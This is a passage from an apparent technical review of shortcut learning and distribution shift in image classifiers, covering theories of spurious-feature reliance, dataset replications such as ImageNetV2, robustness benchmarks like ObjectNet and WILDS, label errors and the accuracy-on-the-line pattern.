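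If x_core is exactly 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, the maximum-margin line ignores the background, even if only one cow in a thousand stands on sand. The correlation alone therefore does not cause the failure in this limit.

Real animals, however, vary in how clearly they appear. Suppose x_core is 0.5 for a barely visible cow and higher for clearer ones. Among a thousand cows on grass, the hardest might be at 0.5. Among ten cows on sand, the hardest might be at 2, because such a small sample is unlikely to include a very hard one. Camels mirror the cows. The table compares two rules, scaled so that the score equals the distance from the line.

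| Image | Core only: x_core | Mixed: 0.8x_core + 0.6x_bg |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest training cow on grass (0.5, +1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hardest training cow on sand (2, −1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| New, barely visible cow on sand (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Both rules classify all the training images correctly, but the mixed rule's boundary is twice as far from the nearest image as the core-only rule's, the largest margin of any line. Training therefore converges to the mixed rule, which misclassifies any new cow on sand with x_core below 0.75. The core-only rule would have classified all of these cows correctly. Adding one barely visible cow on sand and one barely visible camel on grass to the training set would give the core-only rule the largest margin again.

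Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew, and proved bounds on the weight it gives the spurious feature. Let *r* be the size of the core-feature weights needed to separate the exceptions with a margin of 1, divided by the size needed to separate all the data. For a background of ±1,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

Here *r* is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the bounds are 0 and 3, and the actual weight is 0.6. As exceptions become rarer, *r* approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Changing the background then lowers an image's score by about 2, which is enough to misclassify an image with a margin of 1. The argument holds only if larger sets of images need larger weights to separate them. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, but did not prove it. They suspect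 that larger samples contain more rare, difficult images.

### Statistical skew

Even where the maximum-margin line ignores the background, gradient descent can take an extremely long time to reach it. In the earlier case where x_core is always ±1, suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of images. Every image has the same influence in the first step, so the background weight gains 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for each unit the core weight gains.

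Later steps have to reduce the background's relative weight, but the gradients shrink as the margins grow. With exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, the background weight levels off at ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.5, while the core weight grows roughly as the logarithm of training time *t*. Their ratio falls as 1.5/ln *t*, so halving it requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a rate of this form, slower for stronger correlations, for all their tasks without geometric skew, and called the cause a statistical skew.

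To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a set, one with an added spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add weight but no new points, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For linear models on these tasks, geometric and statistical skew fully explain the reliance, because it disappears when both are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways too.

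### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that giving rare examples more weight in the loss helps counter both skews in small models but not in large ones. They trained networks of increasing width to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, giving every group equal total weight. Average accuracy rose with width, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% for the narrowest network to below 40% for networks that fitted every training image. On Waterbirds, a small model reached 73.4% on the worst group, while no model that fitted all the training data exceeded 57.6%. Without the extra weight on rare groups, models of every size had low worst-group accuracy.

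An overparameterised model, which has far more parameters than it needs, can use a shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorise. In their simulation, 300 of 3,000 examples were exceptions to the shortcut. The core features were so noisy that even the best rule based on them would misclassify about 16% of examples, or about 480, so the shortcut required less memorisation. With groups of equal size, the shortcut would have left 1,500 exceptions, and larger models did better on the worst-performing group than smaller ones.

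Greater size therefore does harm only when the majority group is large and the spurious features are more informative than the core ones. Under strict versions of both conditions, Sagawa and colleagues proved that a linear model with enough extra parameters to memorise training examples has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. Their result does not mean that larger models are generally less robust, and they cite evidence that larger models are more robust to some other shifts.

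### A proof for exclusive-or

Most of this theory treats networks as linear or nearly linear, which leaves out how they build features during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed the full course of training for a two-layer network. Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a relation called exclusive-or (XOR). The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining values are noise. The network can use the shortcut directly, but it has to combine the first two values because neither predicts the label on its own.

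Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut starts larger by a factor of about √*d* and soon determines almost every prediction. The margins on the majority examples, where the shortcut holds, then become large, so the gradients shrink and the exclusive-or feature almost stops growing. This resembles gradient starvation, but the proof does not linearise the network. As *d* increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority examples and 0% on the exceptions. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn exclusive-or, up to slowly growing factors.

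The theorem requires the share of exceptions, λ, to shrink faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated training with a larger, fixed share, the shortcut grew and then partly receded, and some neurons learned exclusive-or. The network eventually classified the exceptions correctly, but it kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. In a simplified model with one neuron, the exclusive-or feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. This slower growth with fewer exceptions fits the steep fall in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the exceptions are removed from the training set.

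Another theory seems to reach the opposite conclusion about SGD. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models each training example as a player that can strengthen either a shortcut part or a core part of the network. In this model, gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while the random variation between small batches favours the core feature. In experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it.

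The two results are compatible because they assume different conditions. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result requires batches much larger than *d*, which average out most of the randomness that the other theory depends on. Li and colleagues assume that part of the network already specialises in the core feature, whereas the exclusive-or proof describes a case in which no such part ever forms.

### Underspecification

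D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way can fail in different ways, so the data and the training procedure do not fully determine the outcome. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well in-distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

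"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a standard epidemic model to show that two versions of a model can fit the same data equally well but make different predictions. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period *D*, but early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/*D*. The growth rate is 0.3 per day with β = 1.3 per day and *D* = 1 day, and also with β = 0.4 per day and *D* = 10 days. Both versions therefore fit the early data, but the first predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%. Which version the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting values.

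D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. The seed also affected how much BERT, a language model they trained to rate the similarity of two sentences, relied on associations between gender and occupation as a shortcut. Across seeds, the correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, although scores on the task varied only from 0.87 to 0.90.

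However, random seeds explain only a small part of the accuracy lost. Accuracy on the pixelated images averaged 19.7%, a fall of 56 points, while the spread between seeds was 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, accuracy averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2. Changing the seed produces only some of the possible models, so the true range may be wider, but most of the loss occurred in all 50 networks.

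### Where shortcuts sit in a network

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured which layers are responsible for a shortcut. They trained two networks side by side, one on images with a shortcut and one on matching images without it, and varied which layers learned from which set. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had an error rate of 2.1% after fine-tuning on clean data and 18.2% after fine-tuning on data where the background matched the bird in over 99% of the images.

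Training only the last layer on clean images, on top of layers trained with the shortcut, removed about two-thirds of the extra errors, so the lower layers had kept most of the information about the bird. A last layer trained with the shortcut on top of layers trained on clean images produced almost no extra errors. The last layer therefore causes extra errors only when the layers below it represent the background strongly.

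The pattern was similar across three datasets and four architectures. Earlier layers encoded the spurious feature, and later layers stopped using the core feature. The last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the drop in use of the core feature in the main experiments, but no single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. Some shortcuts were encoded in earlier layers than others, with a watermark in the corner of the image generally encoded before the link between gender and hair colour.

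### What each account predicts about remedies

When the core feature is noisy, the data alone cause the model to rely on a shortcut. A better optimiser cannot prevent this, and avoiding the shortcut lowers in-distribution accuracy. In the other cases, the data make a shortcut possible and the training procedure selects it. Changing either the data or the training procedure can therefore help, and in principle this need not lower in-distribution accuracy.

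| Account | Should help | Should not help |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Removing or randomising the simple feature | Averaging several networks trained in the same way |
| Gradient starvation | Penalising large outputs | Training for longer |
| Geometric skew | New, varied exceptions, or fewer majority images | Duplicating the exceptions |
| Statistical skew | Giving exceptions more weight from the start | Moderately longer training |
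| Memorised exceptions | Removing majority images, or using a smaller model with extra weight on exceptions | Extra weight on exceptions in a model that fits everything |
| Exclusive-or result | Raising the share of exceptions | More data with the same extreme correlation |
| Underspecification | Choosing between models with a test on shifted data | Choosing by in-distribution accuracy |
| Layer measurements | Retraining the last layer on balanced data | Adjusting the same layers in every network |

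The accounts differ most clearly on the effect of giving exceptions more weight. Extra weight balances the early gradients, which counters statistical skew, but it does not move the maximum-margin line, just as a hundred copies of the same cow on sand would not move the line in the table. It should therefore help if training stops early or regularisation keeps the model from fitting every example, and the benefit should fade as a large model trains to completion. Discarding majority images until the groups are equal changes both the gradients and the geometry. Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked in their large models, even though it left less than 5% of the photographs.

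## How much accuracy do models lose on newly collected data?

Researchers built images such as Waterbirds and cats with elephant skin to expose a particular failure, so results on them do not show how much accuracy a model will lose on ordinary new photographs. Researchers began to measure that loss systematically in 2018. Measured losses range from a quarter of a percentage point on handwritten digits to 40–45% on household objects in random positions. Shortcuts explain only part of this, because new images can also be harder to recognise than the old ones or be wrongly labelled.

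### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Dataset replication means repeating the procedure behind an existing test set to obtain new examples of the same kind. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) did this for CIFAR-10, whose images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails sorted under about 75,000 search keywords. The researchers matched each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword, because a class can be narrower than its name suggests. The most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber". One researcher followed the original labelling instructions to select about 9,000 unused thumbnails under the same keywords, and a second discarded the unclear ones. They then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images in the original keyword proportions, leaving out near-duplicates of old images. They ran no classifier on the new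 set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, until it was complete.

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They searched Flickr for pictures from about the same period as ImageNet's and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to check the results. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that contained a named object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some old ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in the original test set. They then drew ten new pictures per class to match that distribution, producing a set of 10,000 images called ImageNetV2.

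| Dataset | Model | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model (PyramidNet) | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model (PNASNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's top-five accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the best models five years earlier. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The 110-layer ResNet's error rate a little more than doubled. Whether better models are more robust therefore depends partly on whether one measures the loss in percentage points or as a relative increase in error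 rate.

### Overfitting to the old test sets

Adaptive overfitting doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on the new images. This problem arises when researchers keep choosing ideas by their scores on the same test images, as they had for almost a decade, and end up with models suited to those particular images. If it had caused the drop, later models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. From AlexNet to PNASNet, however, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet test set and by 28.2 on the new one. Sampling error can't explain the drop either, since it is only about one point with 10,000 images. Retuning the training settings recovered about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10.

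This argument doesn't rule out the possibility that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, since later models would then show no disadvantage. Checking for this requires unused images from the original pool. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) recovered such images for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. MNIST originally had 60,000 test digits, but its creators distributed only 10,000 and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou worked out the forgotten processing steps and rebuilt the missing 50,000 from the source archive. LeNet-5, a classic CNN, had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits and 1.08% on the rebuilt ones. The uncertainty on the first figure is 0.2 points, so twenty-five years of reuse had inflated scores only slightly, at least on this easy task.

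The ranking of the models also hardly changed. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th, while PNASNet fell from first to third. Yadav and Bottou explain why a heavily reused test set can still rank models correctly. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and another makes 170, and they share 160 of these errors. The comparison then depends only on the 50 images that just one of them gets wrong, of which the first misses 40 and the second 10. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance, and the conclusion that the second classifier is better would hold at 95% confidence even if this were one of about 4,500 such comparisons. The estimate of either classifier's error rate becomes unreliable with much less reuse of the test set.

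That explains the ranking on new data from the same source. For harder images, Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each image has a difficulty level and each classifier has a skill level. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two, so harder images lower every score but leave the order of the classifiers unchanged. They present the model only as an illustration, and it would fail if different images were difficult for different classifiers.

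### Noise in choosing the images

Overfitting was an unlikely cause of the accuracy drop, so Recht and colleagues suspected the step in which people chose the images. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pictures, changing only the selection rule.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
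| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels, yet the rule for selecting images alone changed average accuracy by 14 points. The lower accuracy on ImageNetV2 remained puzzling, because its average selection frequency was slightly higher than the old test set's 0.71, so it should have been no harder.

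Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained much of the puzzle in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. With about ten workers per picture, a selection frequency is a noisy estimate. They compare the matching step to choosing coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and matches the piles by keeping only the fair coins that landed heads all ten times, about one in 1,024. Both sets now have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only half the time on the next flip.

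Flickr search results resemble the pile of fair coins, since many of them show the object poorly or not at all. A Flickr picture that eight out of ten workers select is therefore more likely to have had a lucky draw than an ImageNet picture with the same count, because ImageNet's pictures had already passed a similar check. In a simplified version of the problem, the new set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool, in which the intended distribution has the share

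$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

where *n* is the number of workers per picture, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. If both are 2, ten workers give a set that is 71% as intended and 29% unfiltered, and forty workers raise the first share to 91%.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were harder to recognise. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because workers were screened more strictly, but the original data also suggest that the new pictures were harder. When Engstrom and colleagues rebuilt the set using five of the original judgements per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause.

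To correct for the difference, they estimated what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be if its selection frequencies *s* had the same distribution as in the old set:

$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = \int \text{Acc}_{\text{V2}}(s)\, p_{\text{old}}(s)\, ds$$

Direct use of the new judgements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements are still noisy, and the jackknife, a standard statistical correction for this, reduced the drop further to 4.6. A model of the true selection frequencies put the drop at 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5. Even that may be too high, because the model ignores differences between workers and changes in their standards over the years. After the correction, later models no longer improve clearly more on the new images than on the old ones, but they don't improve clearly less either, so there is still no sign of overfitting.

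The models lost nearly 12 points on real photographs that the researchers had checked. Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of that loss to the new images being harder, where it had previously been seen as an unexplained failure on equivalent images.

### How people do on the new images

If the new images were harder for everyone, people should lose accuracy on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in a year-long study, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), in which five of the researchers labelled the images. The five trained on ImageNet pictures but not on ImageNetV2, and wrote a guide to the confusing classes. Each then labelled 1,000 pictures from each set in random order, with no time limit, typically taking 26 seconds per picture.

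Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring to accept any label that was correct for the picture. Ordinary scoring accepts only one label, but a photograph of a desk may contain a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet classes.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
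| Best model in the study | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

All five people scored within one point on the two sets, whereas the models lost about 5 to 8 points. Human A was less accurate than the best model on the old pictures and more accurate on the new ones. With 1,000 pictures per set, a difference of a point or two could be due to chance, but the result was the same for all five people. Three of them had reviewed the labels of the same pictures months earlier and may have remembered some, but the other two people's scores were just as stable.

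People and models had trouble with different pictures. Of the ten pictures that all five people got wrong, nine were of dogs, which ImageNet divides into 118 breeds, and one was of a monkey. Of the 27 pictures that all 72 models got wrong, 19 were of objects.

Workers on Mechanical Turk selected the new pictures less often than the originals, though people who looked carefully found both equally easy. A worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures probably overlooks a small or oddly placed object that someone with half a minute would identify. If so, the new pictures are harder mainly for people in a hurry and for networks.

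The more generous scoring also reduced the models' losses, which had been 11–14 points. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the original drop to ImageNetV2 having more pictures with several correct labels. This explanation may overlap with that of Engstrom and colleagues, since a picture crowded with objects may also have a low selection frequency. Subtracting both effects from the 11.7 points could therefore count part of the drop twice.

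A replication in text separates the source of the data from the way people collected it. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a span of text from the passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write new questions under the original instructions about passages from four sources. They tested more than 100 models using F1, a score for the overlap between the words of the given and the correct answer. On new Wikipedia passages the scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average, again with no sign of overfitting. The other sources were harder for the models:

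| Source of new passages | Average loss, models | Average loss, people |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 points | 3.0 points |

The human labellers here were also researchers who had practised on the task. Their accuracy fell a little on Reddit and Amazon, so those questions may have been slightly harder or less clearly worded, but that accounts for at most about a fifth of the models' drop in accuracy.

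### Household objects in random positions

Replications keep the data source as close to the original as possible, while benchmarks of natural shift change it on purpose. Synthetic shifts are much easier to make, but robustness to them often carries over little or not at all to natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, after testing 204 ImageNet models.

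People who post photographs tend to choose flattering angles and typical settings, so chairs in ImageNet mostly stand upright on floors. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to avoid such regularities. They paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app assigned each worker an object and randomly selected one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, for 600 possible combinations. An animated box showed how to turn the object. Workers saw no example pictures, because these might have influenced which chair or teapot they picked. Of 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers, 50,000 passed the checks. Many of the rejects were photographs of a picture on a screen.

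ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the overlapping classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. Clutter does not explain the drop, since the objects are mostly centred with little in front of them. Training the networks further on some ObjectNet pictures helped only slightly. Barbu and colleagues take this as evidence that the set is hard because of the random positions and settings, rather than the look of phone photographs.

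ObjectNet's controls are incomplete. It includes only objects that a person can safely pick up and move indoors, some objects are more likely than others to appear in someone's hand, and workers could not balance every object in every position. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) also notes that the dataset has its own biases.

### Drawings, sketches and photographs that a network got wrong

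The workers who helped build ImageNet were instructed to avoid drawings and paintings, but two later test sets consist of such pictures. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) describes ImageNet-R as 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch as 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. Sketches lack the colour and most of the texture of real objects, so they are a natural counterpart to the line drawings that VGG-19 failed to recognise.

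ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that a network misclassified. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced the dataset, which was meant to exclude images that a model could classify using simple spurious cues. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how it was built. The creators collected photographs that users had uploaded and tagged, and ran a ResNet-50 on them. They deleted every photograph for which the network's prediction matched the tag or was wrong with low confidence. They then removed by hand the pictures that showed several objects, which left 7,500 photographs from 200 classes.

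*Fast and Useful* (2026) reports the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on 500 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Test set | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (same 100 classes) | Nothing | 77.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same recipe | 66.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 30.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that another ResNet-50 got wrong | 4.3% |

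The sets cover different numbers of these classes, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A separately trained ResNet-50 still misclassified nearly all of ImageNet-A, even with fewer possible classes, so networks of this type evidently make many of the same confident errors.

A score on ImageNet-A is still hard to interpret. If a test set keeps only the images that network A gets wrong, network A scores 0% on it by construction. If network B is just as accurate overall, but only half of its errors are on those images, it scores 50%. Network B would look far more robust, though it only makes different mistakes. ImageNet-A also can't be used to estimate how common such photographs are, because its creators discarded the ones that the network used for filtering got right.

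### Wildlife cameras, hospitals and satellites

The ten datasets in *WILDS* come from applications in which people already use machine learning or want to, and in which the data change between training and use. They include images, molecules, computer code and product reviews. Three of the image datasets illustrate different kinds of shift.

| | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 203,029 | 455,954 | 523,846 |
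| Task | Identify one of 182 species | Detect tumour tissue | Identify one of 62 types of building or land use |
| New at test time | Cameras | Hospital | Years (2016 and later) |
| Main score | F1, averaged over species | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst region |

iWildCam extends the experiment of Beery and colleagues, in which the error rate on animals roughly doubled at new camera locations. It has 323 cameras, more than 200 of them in the training set, so a model can in principle learn what stays constant from one place to the next. Lighting, vegetation and camera angle all differ between cameras, and so does the mix of species. The F1 score combines how many of the model's identifications of a species are right with how many of the actual animals it finds. Averaging over species gives a rare cat as much weight as a common deer, which suits ecologists, who care most about endangered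 animals.

Camelyon17 comes from lymph node slides of patients whose breast cancer may have spread. The model must decide whether a patch of 96 by 96 pixels contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals, and the test patches come from a hospital that is absent from training. Hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and how they stain tissue, and studies of similar data identify staining as the main source of variation. A model trained on several hospitals has seen more than one style of staining and could learn to ignore the differences. Tumour and normal patches are equally common in both the training and test sets, so a change in how often tumours occur cannot explain a loss of accuracy.

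Functional Map of the World (FMoW) tests how well models handle change over time. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, after people had put up new buildings and changed old ones. It also measures accuracy separately in five world regions. An ordinary model correctly classified 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. The most likely cause of this gap is that Africa has far fewer training images, but a different mix of buildings could also contribute.

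Models given ordinary training were substantially less accurate out of distribution than in distribution on all ten WILDS datasets. Because a dataset had to show such a drop to be included, these results do not indicate how often natural shifts reduce accuracy. The WILDS paper also lists shifts that caused no appreciable loss, including new locations in a driving dataset and later years in Amazon and Yelp reviews.

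*ODP-Bench* (2025) brings together 29 out-of-distribution datasets to test methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data. The datasets include changes of camera location, background and demographic group, which earlier work on such predictions had seldom included.

### Wrong labels

If a test image is mislabeled, a model's correct answer counts as an error. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are usually used as its test set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, a third of the images had more than one correct label, and 3.8% contained no object from any ImageNet class. Test sets derived from ImageNet have the same faults.

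If wrong labels are equally common in the old and new sets, they lower both scores and have little effect on the difference. They matter more when a benchmark's creators keep only images that models get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new annotations and 103 classifiers to measure how often such images are mislabeled. Of the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, 28% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Of the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label.

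The increase follows from a simple relation. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *c* the share of mislabelled images that pass the filter and *f* the share of all images that pass it, then the share of wrong labels in the new benchmark is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

With 66 classifiers, *f* is 3.8%, and *c* can be calculated from the other figures as about 21%. Fewer than 2% of correctly labelled images pass the same filter, so a mislabelled image is about twelve times as likely to end up in the "hard" set.

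Careful checking afterwards can remove most of the wrong labels. ImageNet-A began with such a filter, but an annotator who could not see its labels judged only about 10% of them to be wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, so wrong labels cannot account for an accuracy of 4.3%. ImageNet-Hard is a set of pictures that CLIP got wrong in all of 324 zoomed and cropped versions, and 32% of the pictures it took from ImageNet had no correct label. But when Guo rescored models on these pictures with corrected answers, the best model's accuracy changed by only about one point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places in the ranking.

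A related problem with generated test images is that the generator may fail to draw the intended object. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an image generator to apply changes such as snow in small steps, then discards images that no longer belong to their class. The benchmark's own filter made the right decision 88% of the time, compared with 65% for a filter that used CLIP. The measured accuracy loss of a ResNet-50 depended on the filter, and the better filter gave a result closer to the one from images that people had checked.

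### Telling a failed shortcut from other causes

Accuracy can also drop because the mix of classes has changed. Suppose a model identifies 90% of deer and 60% of foxes. Its accuracy is 84% in a forest where 80% of the animals are deer and the rest are foxes, but 66% where those proportions are reversed, even though its accuracy on each species is unchanged. Reporting accuracy for each class separately, or testing with equal numbers of each, removes this effect. The averaged F1 score in iWildCam removes only part of it, because when deer become rare, a larger share of the animals that the model labels as deer are other species, which lowers the score for deer.

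It is harder to establish that a shortcut caused the drop. A network may fail on an upside-down chair in a bathroom because it learned to recognise chairs by the dining rooms around them, which is a shortcut. But it may also have relied on the chair itself and never learned what one looks like upside down. Its accuracy would be equally low in both cases. ObjectNet records the room, camera angle and object rotation for every picture, so researchers can compare pictures that differ in only one of these. Barbu and colleagues found that each of the three lowered accuracy, so backgrounds alone do not explain the drop. The same ambiguity arises with Camelyon17, where a model may have used stain colour as a cue, or may fail to recognise tumour cells in an unfamiliar colour.

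The test is clearer when researchers suspect a particular feature in advance. CivilComments, a text dataset in *WILDS*, contains online comments that people have rated as toxic or not, and records whether each comment mentions any of eight groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. Earlier classifiers had learned to treat such mentions as a sign of toxicity. The benchmark therefore measures a model's accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each group, and reports the lowest of these accuracies. A model that uses the mention of a group as a shortcut will wrongly flag harmless comments about that group, even if its average accuracy is high.

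## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

Accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data for many distribution shifts, often to within about a percentage point. ImageNetV2 was an early sign of this: every model lost accuracy on the new photographs, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Researchers later found the same pattern on satellite images and several other photograph collections, for models including both deep networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They call it accuracy on the line, because the models fall close to a straight line when their accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data. The line is a useful baseline for distinguishing unusually robust models from those that are only more accurate. The pattern does not hold for every shift. In the first large study to look beyond ImageNet, it failed when the data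 came from a different hospital.

### The probit scale

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so equal steps in percentage points are not equally hard. Going from 60% to 61% removes one error in forty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. On an ordinary plot this bends the trend into a curve. Researchers straighten it with the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below *z*. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy on the line then means that

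$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

with the same slope *m* and offset *b* for all the models.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared linear fits on the ordinary and probit scales for 66 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2. A straight line through the ordinary accuracies had an R² of 0.988, meaning it accounted for 98.8% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy, but it missed one model by 4.4 points. On the probit scale, R² was 0.998 and the largest miss was 1.0 point.

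The line also works for models from another collection. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted one to 50 ImageNet models of their own choosing and obtained *m* = 0.946 and *b* = −0.309. These two numbers reproduce the accuracies that Recht and colleagues had measured three years earlier:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, from the line | ImageNetV2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
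| AlexNet | 56.5% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

A simpler line, with a slope of 0.7 and no offset, shows how the loss depends on accuracy.

| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | OOD accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 57.0% | 3.0 points |
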